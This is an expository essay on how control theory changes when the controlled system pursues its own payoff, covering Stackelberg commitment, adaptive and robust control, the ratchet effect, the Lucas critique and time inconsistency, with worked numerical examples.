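# Games between a controller and a plant that pursues its own payoff

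## Plants, controllers and players

Control theory, a branch of mathematics and engineering, studies how to make a changing system behave as someone wants by acting on it while it runs. Engineers call the system (a motor, a furnace or an aircraft, for example) the plant and whatever acts on it the controller. Game theory studies decision makers whose results depend on one another's choices. Both fields took their modern form in the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944 and Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics* in 1948.

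Control theory and game theory overlap when the plant has its own payoff. For example, a central bank tries to influence firms that read its statements and plan around them, and a road authority sets tolls for drivers who would rather not pay. Both institutions are trying to steer a system, as in a control problem, but the firms and drivers have payoffs of their own.

### The feedback loop

Take a furnace that heats a room. The state, x(t), is the set of numbers that sum up everything about the present that matters for the future; here the room temperature will do. The input, u(t), is what the controller does at time t, such as the rate at which it burns fuel. The disturbance, w(t), is whatever affects the room without the controller's say, like someone opening a window. One equation ties them together:

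x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

The function f is the model of the plant. It maps the present state, the input and the disturbance to the next state.

A policy is the controller's whole rule from what it observes to what it does. "Burn at full rate below 19 degrees, otherwise switch off" is a policy, while burning at full rate at seven o'clock this morning is a single input. The engineer compares policies using a cost function, usually a sum over time of terms such as the squared distance from 20 degrees plus the fuel burned. In optimal control, the engineer looks for the policy with the lowest total. The two main methods, Richard Bellman's dynamic programming and Lev Pontryagin's maximum principle, date from the 1950s (Cao, 2020, *Merging game theory and control theory in the era of AI*).

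All of this assumes that f stays the same whichever controller is installed, an assumption so natural that engineers seldom state it. They can test a furnace with whatever inputs they like, compute the best policy for the f they measured, and install it later, because the furnace responds to the same inputs in the same way whichever thermostat controls it.

### A game with two moves each

Shamma (2019), in *Game theory, learning, and control systems*, defines a game by its players, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's actions. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's action is a best response to the others' actions, so no player gains by changing only its own action.

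The running example is a small game in which the controller picks Up or Down and the plant picks Left or Right. Each cell lists the controller's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose the controller and the plant move at the same time. If the plant goes Left, Up gives the controller 1 and Down gives it 0. If the plant goes Right, Up gives the controller 3 and Down gives it 2. Up is better for the controller by 1 either way. The plant can predict this, and its best response to Up is Left. Up-Left is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and the controller gets 1.

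*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses these payoffs to show the value of commitment, which is the ability to fix a policy in advance and keep to it even when deviating would give a higher payoff. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, sees the commitment and chooses its best response. The standard example is a firm that fixes its output before its rival does. If the controller commits to Down, the plant gets 0 from Left and 1 from Right, so it chooses Right. The controller now gets 2, and the plant does no worse than before.

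The controller gets the extra payoff by giving up the option of Up in a way the plant can observe. As Conitzer points out, a controller that had only announced Down would gain 1 by switching back to Up, whatever the plant did. The plant would expect this and still go Left.

The controller can do better still by committing to a probability for each move instead of to a single move. Suppose it plays Down with probability q. The plant then expects q from Right and 1 − q from Left, so it goes Right whenever q is above one half. The controller then expects 3(1 − q) + 2q, or 3 − q, which approaches 2.5 as q falls toward one half. It gets 2.49 at q = 0.51 and 2.499 at q = 0.501. The plant has to know q but must not see which move was drawn before it chooses. If it could see the move, even odds would give the controller only 1.5, the average of 1 and 2.

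At exactly even odds, the plant is indifferent between Left and Right. The controller gets 2.5 if the plant goes Right, but only 0.5 if it goes Left, which is worse than Nash play. The usual convention, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, breaks ties in the leader's favour, so the controller's Stackelberg value (the best payoff it can attain as leader) is 2.5.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call a commitment like this one unstable, because the follower has another reply that is just as good for itself and worse for the leader. They prove that this is typical. For almost all payoff tables, the leader's best commitment is either a single definite move that is stable or a random mix that is unstable. In almost all games the leader can still get as close to the value as it likes by shifting its commitment slightly, so that the follower strictly prefers the intended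 reply. But the closer the leader gets to the value, the less a careless or spiteful follower loses by hurting it. In the example, the controller earns 2.4 at q = 0.6, and the plant loses 0.2 by going Left. At q = 0.501 the plant loses only 0.002.

The controller gets 1, 2 or 2.5 from the same table, depending only on what it can commit to. Commitment can also backfire. A player who commits to Rock in rock-paper-scissors, and lets the opponent know, will lose. Conitzer shows that the best commitment to a mixed strategy never leaves the leader below its Nash payoff, at least when the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor or the leader can break them with a small adjustment.

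### What the plant responds to

A passive plant in the same table has no payoff and goes Right with a fixed probability r, whatever the controller's policy. The controller's expected payoff is 1 + 2r from Up and 2r from Down, so Up is better for every r, and no commitment can improve on it. The controller gained by leading in the earlier game only because the plant's behavior depended on the controller's policy.

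A passive plant's f stays the same when the controller's policy changes. The same state, input and disturbance lead to the same next state, whichever rule produced the input. A strategic plant chooses what it does to serve its own payoff, so its behaviour may depend on the controller's whole policy, including what the plant expects the controller to do later. The physics need not change. One can write the plant's decision as an extra input, v(t), so that x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), v(t), w(t)). This f also stays the same when the policy changes, but the rule by which the plant picks v may change.

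*Half-a-Century Evolution of Dynamic Game Theory* (Başar, 2026) revisits a small game from a 1974 paper by Başar that illustrates how far this can go. The state is a single number that both sides want to bring near zero. Each side tries to minimize the square of the final state plus the squares of its own inputs. Both apply one input at the same time, and then the controller applies another.

Suppose the state starts at 7. In one Nash equilibrium, the controller pushes it by −2 and the plant by −1, which leaves it at 4. The controller then halves the state to 2, which minimizes the sum of the squares of this second push and the final state. Over the whole game, the squares of a player's own pushes plus the square of the final state add up to 12 for the controller and 5 for the plant.

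In another equilibrium, the controller's rule for its last move has an extra term. The controller subtracts half of the state, then adds 7/8 of the amount by which the state's square exceeds 4. If the state is 2 at that point, the extra term is zero and the controller just halves the state. If the plant has pushed less and left the state higher, the extra term pushes it back up, which hurts the plant. The plant therefore pushes by −4 and the controller by only −1, which brings the state to exactly 2, and the controller then halves it. In this equilibrium the controller's total loss is 3 and the plant's is 17.

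In both cases the last observed input is minus half the state. The cases differ only in what the controller would have done if the plant had slacked, and the controller never had to do it. A passive plant could not have responded to that threat. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the controller, so the plant has to believe that the controller is committed to it. Başar notes that in this family of equilibria, only the one without the extra term remains an equilibrium from every point onwards. He also shows that it is the only equilibrium left when a little random noise is added, if the noise can push the state anywhere.

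Having a payoff and foreseeing the policy are two separate properties, though, and plants come in more than two kinds.

| Kind of plant | Payoff of its own | What its next move depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | None | The present state, input and disturbance |
| Rule-following | Possibly, but the rule never adjusts to it | Past moves, through a fixed rule |
| Learning | Yes | Past moves and the payoffs they brought |
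| Foresighted | Yes | The controller's whole policy, including moves it has not yet made |

A program that repeats whatever its opponent did last follows a rule. A driver who tries different routes and gradually favours the quicker ones is learning. A firm that delays an investment because it expects a tax cut next year has foresight. A researcher can test for foresight by keeping the entire history the same and changing only what the plant expects the controller to do in the future. If the plant's current move changes, the plant has foresight.

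The standard equation can describe a learner as well as a furnace, although ordinary language distinguishes them because the learner pursues a payoff. The state can include a rule-follower's memory or a learner's running tally of the payoffs its actions have earned. This makes f fixed again, so the standard equation holds, but the state is larger and the controller may not be able to see it. Shamma accordingly treats a learning rule as a type of dynamical system. Only foresight breaks the assumption that f stays fixed when the policy changes.

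### What "stops applying" can mean

Some control theorists distinguish plants from players by whether they pursue a payoff. Zhang, Wang and Guo (2020), in *On game-based control systems and beyond*, observe that control theory usually assumes plants with "no objectives or payoffs to pursue actively by themselves". They hold that neither traditional control theory nor traditional game theory applies directly when the plant consists of agents with their own interests, and propose a hybrid in which a regulator acts on agents that play a game among themselves. Cheng and Liu (2020), in *Optimization via game theoretic control*, say that games differ from control in having intelligent objects, which are capable of "anti-control", though they admit that the distinction is murky.

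Both papers come from one laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and not everyone in the field draws the boundary so sharply. Shamma, by contrast, starts from the fact that control theorists have long treated disturbances and modelling errors as moves by an opponent who wants the controller to do badly. On this view, even the control of a passive machine involves a game.

The objection "cannot be applied directly" is also vague. It could mean that the controller's model is wrong, that its optimum is wrong, or that its tools are useless, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

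The model is wrong if the f that the engineer measured under the old policy no longer holds under the new one. *Control Theory vs Game Theory* (Cheng, 2015) compares a linear system with one controller to the same system with two players, and a one-dimensional version of it illustrates the error. Without any input, a deviation x grows at rate x. The controller applies −x, which cancels this growth. The plant also tries to keep deviations small, and weights their square nine times as heavily as the square of its own effort. Its best response is −3x, so deviations shrink at rate 3.

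When the controller raises its push to −5x, the plant gains less from its own effort, so its best response falls to −x and the total rate of shrinkage is 5. An engineer who assumed the plant was passive would have predicted 7, believing that the plant naturally shrinks at rate 2. The original data were accurate, but the engineer mistook the plant's response to one policy for a property of the plant.

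In the two-by-two game, the same mistake can last indefinitely. A controller that plays Up will see Left every time and conclude that the plant always goes Left. Up is the best input against such a plant, so the controller will keep playing it and collect only data that confirm its conclusion.

A wrong optimum is a separate problem that better measurement does not fix. Even if the controller knows every payoff in the table and predicts the plant perfectly, it will pick Up and get 1 if it chooses the best response to the plant's behaviour. Committing to Down would have brought 2. The procedure is flawed because it treats the plant's behaviour as fixed at the moment of choice, even though the controller's policy helped to produce that behaviour. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott focused largely on this flaw in their well-known attack on optimal control in economic policy.

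The claim that the tools are useless is the easiest of the three to test, and the evidence is against it. Başar dates the modern study of games played over time, outside the case of pure conflict, to three papers from around 1970. Later work kept the tools of control theory, namely a state equation, policies that map observations to inputs, and quadratic costs. In Cheng's example, the lone controller finds its optimal policy by solving a matrix equation called the Riccati equation. With two players there are two such equations, which have to be solved together because each contains the other player's feedback. Finding the best commitment in a table like the one above is also routine computation. Conitzer describes a method that solves one linear program for each of the follower's moves and keeps the best result, and it stays fast as the table grows.

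The tools no longer guarantee a single answer. Several publications of the early 1970s had claimed that games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs admit only equilibria in which each policy is linear in the state. Başar's miniature game is a counterexample, with uncountably many equilibria, both linear and nonlinear. These include the two worked out above, one with costs of 12 and 5 and the other with costs of 3 and 17.

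## The case for treating the plant's aims as uncertainty

A controller can observe a plant's behaviour but not its aims. If a firm and a furnace responded identically to every input, the same policy would be best for both, even though only the firm has a payoff. A control theorist can therefore treat an unknown payoff as one more reason the plant is unpredictable, like worn parts or bad weather. Control theory has two mature methods for such plants. An adaptive controller learns the plant's behaviour while running, and a robust controller is designed for the worst behaviour in a stated set.

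### Learning the behaviour

Adaptive control begins with a parametrised model, which is an equation whose form the engineer knows but whose numbers are unknown. Suppose a deviation x multiplies by an unknown factor a in each period, and the controller then adds its input:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t)

If the controller knew the value of a, it would apply −a·x(t) and remove the deviation in one step. Suppose the true value is 1.2 and the controller's first guess is 0.

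The controller improves its guess by recursive estimation. It predicts the next state, compares the prediction with what happens, and corrects the estimate by part of the error, so it has to store only the latest estimate. Suppose the deviation starts at 1. With a guess of 0, the controller predicts that the deviation will vanish by itself and does nothing, but the deviation rises to 1.2. Only a = 1.2 would fit this exactly. The controller moves its estimate halfway there, to 0.6, because in practice noise could have caused part of the error. The next two corrections bring the estimate to 0.9 and then 1.05, while the deviation falls to 0.72, then 0.22, then 0.03.

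At every step the controller acted as if its current estimate were the true value, an approach engineers call certainty equivalence. This lets them reuse any design method for known plants, but the controller learns only by accident. If it estimates that a valve has no effect, it leaves the valve shut, which produces no data that could correct the estimate.

In dual control, the controller also chooses inputs to learn about the plant. It might occasionally open the valve, accepting a small loss to gain information. Ortega and Braun (2010) note in *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule* that computing the best mix of steering and probing is generally intractable even for toy problems, so nearly all research goes into approximations.

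In one approximation, the controller holds a list of possible plants, each with a policy tailored to it. At each step it draws one plant from the list, using probabilities based on the evidence so far, and applies that plant's policy. The draws are meant to concentrate on the true plant, but this can fail. Suppose the list has three hypotheses and the first is true. The second makes the same predictions as the first in one region of the state space but not elsewhere, while the third is wrong everywhere. If the policies applied keep the plant in the region where the first two hypotheses agree, the controller will soon rule out the third but never get evidence against the second.

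Ortega and Braun prove convergence under two conditions. Boundedness requires the evidence collected under any one policy to stay within a fixed band around its average, so that an unlucky run of data cannot rule out the true hypothesis. Consistency requires, roughly, that if the controller cannot tell two hypotheses apart while applying the right policy, the same actions are right under both. The set-up also assumes that every plant on the list responds to past inputs and outputs, and to the current input, with fixed probabilities. A firm can be on the list as long as it responds this way.

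### A follower with unknown costs

*Adaptive learning in two-player Stackelberg games with application to network security* (Yang, Poovendran and Hespanha, 2021) applies adaptive control to a plant with its own payoff, in a Stackelberg game that the controller leads. The controller does not know the plant's costs or all the actions available to the plant. It knows only that the plant's response is a function of the controller's action, from a family with unknown parameters. The family can be very flexible, such as weighted sums of many small bumps.

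The controller runs two processes at once. In the first, it compares the plant's action and its own resulting cost with its predictions, and adjusts the parameters until the gap falls below a chosen threshold. In the second, it changes its action in whatever direction lowers its predicted cost. That prediction includes the plant's reaction to the change, so the controller avoids the mistake that led to Up in the two-by-two game.

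Yang and colleagues prove that the predicted cost comes within the threshold of the actual cost in finite time, and that the controller's action approaches a point where no small change would lower the predicted cost. The parameter estimates may still be wrong. To get them right, the controller needs persistent excitation, meaning its actions keep varying enough for every parameter to affect the data measurably within a fixed period. If no member of the family fits the plant exactly, the same results hold as long as the threshold is larger than the misfit.

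A simulated network attack illustrates this. A router splits one unit of traffic between two links, and an attacker has enough junk traffic to flood one of them. The attacker's best response is to flood whichever link carries more. The router settles on an even split, which is the Stackelberg solution, and half of its traffic gets through. Without added noise, the router's eight parameter estimates do not reach their true values, though its predictions are accurate near the even split. A short burst of random variation in the split is enough to correct the estimates.

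Halfway through the run, the attacker's goal changes, and it now cares three times as much about the first link. The router adapts again, moving toward sending a quarter of its traffic over that link. The attacker still floods the first link, and the other three quarters of the traffic gets through.

This is about the best evidence for the control theorist's case. The router reaches the leader's payoff without estimating what the attacker wants, and it recovers when the attacker's goal changes. But the simulated attacker always best-responds to the current split and never floods the emptier link to mislead the router. The proof depends on this behavior, because the parameter error is certain to shrink only if one fixed set of parameters explains all the plant's responses.

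### Preparing for the worst

Robust control does not require learning. In an interview with Zhang (2019), *Challenges and opportunities facing game theory and control*, Başar said that optimal control is a game with one player. Robust control adds the imagined opponent that Shamma described, whose objective is exactly opposite to the controller's. Economists have also used the method, notably Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent in their 2008 book *Robustness*.

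The best-known version is H-infinity control. For a state that is a single number, with all weights set to one except the price s, the cost is

J = x(T)² + Σ [x(t)² + u(t)² − s·w(t)²]

where the sum runs from t = 0 to T − 1. The controller chooses a policy to make J small, and the adversary chooses the disturbances w to make it large. The adversary pays s for each unit of squared disturbance, since otherwise it could push without limit. The controller looks for the policy with the lowest worst case:

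min over policies, max over disturbances, of J

If the state starts at zero and this value is also zero, the squared deviations and inputs add up to at most s times the sum of the squared disturbances. Mazumdar (2020), in *Interplay Between Game Theory and Control Theory*, writes the same guarantee with s = γ², where γ is the attenuation level. A smaller s gives a stronger guarantee but requires a more forceful controller, and below some threshold no policy can meet the guarantee.

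The guarantee holds whatever causes the disturbance, including a plant's self-interest, but the controller plans for an enemy even when it does not have one. In the two-by-two game, Up guarantees the controller 1 and Down guarantees it 0, so a worst-case designer picks Up and gets 1. Down would bring 0 only if the plant went Left, which would lower the plant's own payoff by 1. The plant has no reason to make that move, so the designer could have had 2 by picking Down.

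A one-move game shows the same problem in numbers. The state starts at 12, the controller adds u and the plant adds v. Each side wants to minimise its own cost, which is the square of the final state plus the square of its own push. If both best-respond, each pushes by −4, the state ends at 4, and the controller's cost is 16 + 16 = 32. An H-infinity controller with s = 2 instead treats v as a hostile disturbance. It expects the plant to push by +4, so it pushes by −8. The actual plant best-responds to that with −2. The state ends at 2, but the controller's cost is 4 + 64 = 68, more than double what it was when both sides best-responded.

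### An adversary that pays for leaving the script

Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control*, look for a middle course. They keep the fictitious adversary but charge it for departing from what the other players' policies prescribe. In the one-move game, the controller would minimise the largest value that the adversary can give to

(12 + u + v′)² + u² − m(v′ − v)²

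where v is the plant's actual push and v′ is the adversary's imagined one. When m is very large, the adversary has to copy the plant, and the result is a Nash equilibrium. When m falls to zero and the adversary pays a separate price s for pushing at all, the result is an H-infinity problem.

With m = 2, the controller pushes by −6 and the plant by −3. The controller is now prepared for a plant that does nothing, which is less hostile than the plant that pushes the wrong way. The table compares the three designs when the plant best-responds and when it unexpectedly pushes by +4.

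| Design | Controller's push | Cost if the plant best-responds | Cost if the plant pushes by +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −4 | 32 | 160 |
| Strategically robust, m = 2 | −6 | 45 | 136 |
| H-infinity, s = 2 | −8 | 68 | 128 |

In this example the middle design gets three quarters of the protection for little more than a third of the extra cost.

Velasevic and colleagues show why a designer might want some of this protection. In their example, two players share a state that grows by 5% per step if left alone, and each player's payoff falls with its own effort and with the final deviation. In the Nash equilibrium, they do so little that the state shrinks by only about 2% per step, and it would grow if either player did slightly less. When one player hedges with m = 1.2, the state shrinks by more than half per step.

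The simulations show the same trade-off on a larger scale. In a network with one central node and four around it, hedging raises the central node's cost from 2.45 to 4.51 when its neighbours behave as expected. When two of them turn hostile, the cost is 9.18 with hedging and 19.70 without. In another test, one player's partner has a random bias in its inputs. Hedging lowers the player's median cost from 5.18 to 4.40 and its 95th percentile from 43.74 to 33.03, but slightly raises the cost in the mildest cases.

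When every player hedges, all of them can earn more even if nothing goes wrong. Four simulated firms that compete on quantity each earn 46.31 with m = 5, 52.97 with m = 2 and 48.48 with m = 1. Each firm produces less in case its rivals flood the market, and the lower total supply raises profits, presumably at the customers' expense.

Hedging also helps with the multiple equilibria that Başar found in linear games with quadratic costs. Velasevic and colleagues prove that, over a finite horizon and under conditions the designer can check along the way, exactly one strategically robust equilibrium has policies that remain optimal for every player from every point onwards. It is linear in the state, and the designer can compute it from a set of coupled Riccati equations.

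However, the method gives up part of the control theorist's premise. The adversary's penalty depends on what the other players' policies prescribe, which the designer works out from those players' costs. The model therefore includes the plant's payoff again, and only departures from the plant's predicted behaviour count as uncertainty.

### Agency as a property of the controller

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) stays closer to that premise. It studies AI agents that run inside a controller and may retune it, switch to a different one, call outside tools, rearrange the software or revise the goal. It defines agency as "runtime decision authority" over these parts of the control system and sorts it into five levels, from a fixed rule to an agent that rewrites its own objectives. At every level, whatever the agent can change becomes another variable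 in a larger feedback loop.

Eslami and Yu's main result is a stability budget. If the agent changed nothing, deviations would die out at some rate γ. Retuning, redesign, delays, switching and rearrangement each subtract from γ, and the loop is stable if the remainder is positive. An agent that retunes quickly must therefore switch controllers less often. In one simulation with two controllers, each stable on its own, the theory requires an average of at least 1.30 seconds between switches, and the loop became unstable below about 1.2 seconds. Eslami and Yu describe the condition as sufficient but conservative, and admit that its constants may be hard to verify for large language models.

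Agency in this sense has little to do with having a payoff. A thermostat that rewrites its own set point has agency, but a firm that maximises profit by a fixed rule does not. The account shows that control theory can handle a system whose goals change, if they change slowly enough. However, the physical plant in the model is passive, and the agent does not face anyone who plans around its policy, so the account does not cover what happens when the plant itself looks ahead.

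### The ratchet effect

Economic planners have faced that problem too. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, traces it to studies of Soviet planning from the 1950s. When a factory met or exceeded its target, the planners raised the target for later years, which weakened the manager's incentive to produce more. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, says that using current performance to set future targets is an almost universal feature of economic planning. In his model, the enterprise knows the feedback rule for targets and weighs the reward for producing more today against tougher targets later.

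A stripped-down model shows what this does to adaptive control. The controller sets a target q, observes the output y, and corrects the target by a fraction k of the surprise:

q(t+1) = q(t) + k·(y(t) − q(t))

This is recursive estimation again, with the target as the controller's running estimate of what the plant will produce. In each period the plant earns

b·(y − q) − y²/2

The plant gains b for every unit above the target, loses b for every unit below, and incurs an effort penalty that rises with output. A payoff one period later is worth a fraction d as much.

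A plant that ignores the updating takes the target as given. The last unit it produces brings b and requires y in effort, so it produces y = b.

A foresighted plant also counts the effect on later targets. One extra unit today raises the next target by k. It raises the one after that by k(1 − k), since the controller keeps a fraction 1 − k of the old target at each update, and the next by k(1 − k)², and so on. Each unit of target costs the plant b. Discounted to today, the extra unit therefore costs

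b·[dk + d²k(1 − k) + d³k(1 − k)² + …] = b·dk / (1 − d(1 − k))

The plant stops where the bonus b equals the effort y plus this future cost:

y = b − b·dk / (1 − d(1 − k)) = b(1 − d) / (1 − d(1 − k))

For d = 0.9 and k = 0.5, this is 0.1b/0.55, or about 0.18b. The plant holds back more than four fifths of what it would produce under a fixed target.

Dividing top and bottom by 1 − d gives y = b / (1 + kd/(1 − d)), so output falls as k rises for any d above zero. For d = 0.9, y = b/(1 + 9k).

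| Share of the surprise that the controller adds to the target (k) | Output of a foresighted plant (d = 0.9) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00b |
| 0.05 | 0.69b |
| 0.1 | 0.53b |
| 0.5 | 0.18b |
| 1 | 0.10b |

With a passive plant, the usual objection to a high k is that the target will follow noise. Here, raising k also makes the plant withhold more of the output that the controller is trying to estimate. A more patient plant withholds even more, and at d = 0.99 and k = 0.5 it produces only about 0.02b.

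None of this would show up in the controller's own measurements. When k = 0.5, the gap between the target and 0.18b halves every period, and the prediction errors shrink toward zero. An engineer who looked only at those errors would conclude, correctly in a sense, that the estimator had converged.

Probing the target with random changes does not help either. The plant's payoff is linear in the target, so adding random amounts to it does not change the trade-off that determines output, and the plant still produces 0.18b. The controller would correctly learn that output does not depend on the target's level. It would then predict an output of 0.18b if the target were permanently fixed, but the plant would produce b.

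The data vary enough to identify both the level of output and its response to the target, so persistent excitation holds. The condition that fails is that the plant's response rule does not depend on the controller's policy. Yang and colleagues need a constant true parameter for their estimate to approach, and the plants on Ortega and Braun's list respond only to what has already happened. But in the ratchet model, the parameter the controller estimates depends on k, which is a feature of the estimator.

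A planner who updates targets by a fixed formula may simply be a bad planner, and Laffont and Tirole (1988) place Weitzman's model among those with "nonoptimal mechanisms". *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) had already recast the problem as one in which the firm knows more about its productive possibilities than the planner does. Laffont and Tirole point out that, without commitment, the party with discretion can use whatever the other side reveals. A cleverer planner learns more from each observation, which gives the firm more reason to reveal nothing. Laffont and Tirole's analysis emphasizes pooling, where firms with different abilities behave alike so that output does not reveal their abilities. Bhaskar reaches a starker result in a model with learning, in which no effort level strictly between the lowest and the highest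 can be implemented in the current period.

People hold back in this way in experiments. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, studied workers who might expect firms to respond to high output by demanding more or cutting pay. They found substantial ratchet effects when the labour market had no competition. Competition nearly eliminated these effects without a better estimator, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers.

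A control theorist could reply that the engineer should treat k itself as the controller's action. Output would then be a fixed function of that action, and the method of Yang and colleagues could learn it. The planner might hold k at 0.5 for some years, then at 0.1, and watch output rise from 0.18b to 0.53b. This would work if the plant believed each time that k would last. If it expected the planner to use the results to choose the next k, it would have a reason to distort its response to k as well. At some level the planner has to fix a rule and keep to it even after learning something that makes a change attractive. Economists call this the problem of time inconsistency.

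Robust control does not need a fixed response rule, so its guarantee holds even if the plant plans ahead, as long as the plant's behaviour stays within the stated set. The H-infinity formula takes the maximum over disturbances after the policy is chosen, so it already covers the worst that an adversary who knows the policy can do. But the guarantee can be too weak to guide a decision. If a planner knew only that output lies between zero and b, the guaranteed output would be zero for every value of k, and the planner would have no reason to update the target more slowly.

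## The case that control theory fails against foresight

The planner in the ratchet model could not use output measured under one updating rule to predict output under another. In his 1976 paper "Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique", the economist Robert Lucas raised the same problem for economic policy in general. A year later, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that optimal control would mislead a government even if its model of the economy were perfect.

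### The Lucas critique

In May 1973 *Business Week* wrote that control theory had "swept into the economics profession" within two or three years (quoted in Gordon Rausser's *Dynamics Stochastic Modeling*). Kendrick (1976), in *Applications of Control Theory to Macroeconomics*, counted about fifty macroeconomic models to which researchers had applied it, some with a single equation and others with more than three hundred. The standard procedure was to estimate from past data how firms and households respond to taxes, interest rates and so on, then compute the best policy while holding those responses fixed.

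Lucas objected that firms and households choose their responses based on the policy they expect, so equations estimated under one policy will not hold under a new one.

A one-variable model from Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, makes the problem easy to locate. Let x be the deviation of inflation from its target, v the private sector's decision and u the government's:

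x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·v(t) + c·u(t)

If the private sector follows the rule v = g·x, this becomes

x(t+1) = (a + b·g)·x(t) + c·u(t)

An economist who fits past data finds only the sum a + b·g. If a new policy changes g, as the controller changed the plant's response by pushing harder in Cheng's example, the sum changes too.

Chatelain and Ralf treat the critique mainly as a measurement problem. Central banks raise interest rates when inflation rises, and higher rates then lower inflation, so the data mix two effects of opposite sign. Lucas held that nobody could separate them even in principle. Chatelain and Ralf call this an overstatement, because economists can look for outside events that affect only one side of the loop. They are probably right, but this answers only part of the critique. Even with a perfect estimate of a + b·g under the old policy, an economist cannot predict g under a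 new one without a theory of how people choose it.

When Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace read Lucas's paper in the spring of 1973, they ended their long-standing project at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis to estimate a Keynesian model and control it optimally, as Sargent recalls in *Adaptation of Macro Theory to Rational Expectations*. Other economists tried to repair the models. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* describes a way to simulate an existing model while expectations adjust to each policy. The method assumes rational expectations, meaning that people's forecasts are right on average, given what they know.

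### Kydland and Prescott's argument

Correcting the government's model does not make control theory yield the optimal policy. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) assume that policymakers agree on what they want and know the size and timing of every effect of their policies. They still conclude that nothing can make control theory suitable for planning an economy if the public has rational expectations, because such planning is a game against people who look ahead.

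One of their examples is a flood plain. Society would be best off if nobody built there, but once there are houses, it is worth paying for dams and levees. If people knew the government would never protect the houses, they would not build any. But they expect protection, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams and levees. The government does the best thing available at each point, and the outcome is still worse than an empty flood plain.

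Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, letting everyone use it is efficient, but a government that did this every time would get fewer inventions. Kydland and Prescott also suspected that oil companies in the 1970s were delaying the development of new sources because they expected price controls. Supporters of a tax on "excessive" oil profits argued correctly that it could not affect past investments, but it could affect future ones.

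The general case needs only two periods. The government chooses policies u1 and u2, the public chooses v1 and v2, and social welfare S depends on all four. Because the public looks ahead, v1 depends on u2 as well as on u1. By the second period v1 is in the past, so the government chooses u2 to satisfy

∂S/∂u2 + (∂S/∂v2)·(∂v2/∂u2) = 0

A government that chooses the whole plan at the start has to count one more effect:

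∂S/∂u2 + (∂S/∂v2)·(∂v2/∂u2) + (∂v1/∂u2)·[∂S/∂v1 + (∂S/∂v2)·(∂v2/∂v1)] = 0

The factor ∂v1/∂u2 measures how strongly the public's first choice responds to the policy it expects in the second period. The bracket measures how much that choice affects welfare, directly and through v2. The two conditions agree if either the factor or the bracket is zero. Otherwise, the u2 that was best at the start is no longer best when the second period comes, which is the general form of time inconsistency.

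Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each period's choice is the best one given what has already happened and that the government will choose later policies in the same way. A government that is free to decide afresh each period will end up with the consistent policy, which is usually worse than the optimal plan. This happens even though the government considers the whole future at every step. Chatelain and Ralf cite the economist Guillermo Calvo, who showed in 1978 that the problem arises even when the government wants only what is best for the public.

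Dynamic programming starts with the last period, finds the best action for every possible state, and works backwards. According to this argument, it fails against a foresighted plant because it relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, the principle that the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from the state reached so far. This is true if today's state depends only on past and present inputs, because the controller then loses nothing by leaving tomorrow's decision until tomorrow. If the plant has foresight, today's state also depends on the inputs it expects. When the backward calculation reaches u2, it treats v1 as given and so drops the third term.

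### An inflation example

Kydland and Prescott's main example concerns inflation and unemployment. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only if inflation is higher than people expected. A simple version uses output instead of unemployment. Let p be inflation, e the inflation that the public expects, and y = p − e the amount by which output exceeds its normal level. The controller wants no inflation and an output of 2 above normal, so it tries to minimise

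p² + (y − 2)²

Suppose inflation has so far varied randomly around zero, and the public expects zero. The data will show output y equal to inflation p, as if each point of inflation raised output by a point. A controller that treats expected inflation e as fixed at 0 minimises p² + (p − 2)², so it picks p = 1 and expects a loss of 1 + 1 = 2.

But if inflation stays at 1, the public will come to expect it. The controller's best choice for a given e is p = (2 + e)/2, so it now picks 1.5. The table shows what happens if, after each round, the public comes to expect the latest inflation rate and the controller then optimises again.

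| Round | Expected inflation (e) | Controller's choice (p) | Output above normal (y) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 6.13 |
| Limit | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

A public that foresees the controller's reasoning expects inflation of 2 from the start, as in the last row, because p = e = 2 is the only point at which its forecast comes true. If the controller could commit to p = 0, the public would expect zero inflation, output would still be normal, and the loss would be 4. A controller that stays free to choose p therefore ends up with inflation of 2 and no extra output.

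At p = e = 0, a small rise in inflation lowers the loss at a rate of 4 if expectations do not change. The matching rise in expectations, which is the third term of the two-period condition, increases the loss at the same rate. If the controller counted both effects, it would leave inflation at zero. But expectations have already formed by the time it acts, so only the first effect remains.

In the last row, the controller predicts the public correctly and p = 2 is the best response to e = 2, so the controller is in the same trap as the one that played Up in the two-by-two game.

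Kydland and Prescott ran a similar loop in a larger model, where the government can offer firms an investment tax credit. A firm pays for a project over two periods, so its decision to start one depends on the credit it expects in the second. At first the government offers no credit. Economists estimate how firms invest, the government computes the best policy as if that behaviour were fixed, firms adjust, and the economists estimate again.

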